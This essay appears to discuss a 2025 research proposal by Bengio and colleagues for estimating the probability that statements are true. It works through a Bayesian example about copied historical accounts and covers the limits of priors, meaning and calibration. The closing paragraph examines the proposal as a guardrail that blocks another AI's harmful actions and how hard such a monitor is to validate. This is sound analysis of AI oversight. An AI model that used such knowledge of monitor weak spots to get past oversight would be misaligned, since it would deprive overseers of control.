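P(statement is true | data) = Σ P(statement is true | theory) × P(theory | data)

A text counts as evidence that somebody wrote something, and the theories have to explain why they wrote it. Suppose five histories say that a medieval king was poisoned, and the claim had a probability of 0.5 before we read them. If each historian judged independently and was right 80% of the time, the odds that the king was poisoned are 4⁵ to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If all five copied one chronicle that was right 80% of the time, the odds are only 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

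Suppose both explanations were equally plausible at first. Five matching accounts are much more likely if the historians copied, so the probability of copying rises to 75%. The probability of poisoning, averaged over both explanations, is then 85%. A model that imitated the histories would state the poisoning as fact. The 85% figure can be calculated without anyone labeling the claim true or false.

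The argument assumes that at least one of the theories under consideration is close to the truth and that its prior probability is not too small. Because nobody could list all the theories, it also assumes that a neural network can approximate the posterior. Finally, it assumes that "true" means the same thing in the theories as it does to the people asking.

The data may not distinguish between the theories that matter. If one theory is that experts are right about a subject and another is that they all share a misconception, and both predict the same texts, no amount of text will change their relative odds, so the answer depends on the prior. A defender can reply that rival theories often differ about experiments or future events, and that where they don't, an intermediate probability is the appropriate answer. But that probability still depends on a prior that nobody can check. The 80%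 reliability in the example also has to be estimated, and historians may be less reliable about poisonings than about the dates and battles that other records confirm.

It is just as difficult to determine what a learned quantity means. A network could learn one that tracks whether an expert would agree with a claim instead of whether the claim is true. The two would match on nearly every example that people can verify but differ on the questions the system was built to answer.

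Approximating this posterior is also a far larger task than approximating one for a small adapter, and even that sometimes failed badly. The 2025 proposal is a research plan and reports no trained system. Developers could test such a system on withheld measurements and events that later resolve, but its calibration might not carry over to other kinds of questions.

That gap is serious because Bengio and colleagues mainly want to use the system as a guardrail, which would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and block the action if the estimate is too high. If the limit were 1%, even a direct check would need about 300 independent cases, all without harm, to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below the limit, and some of the harms are too severe to allow even once.
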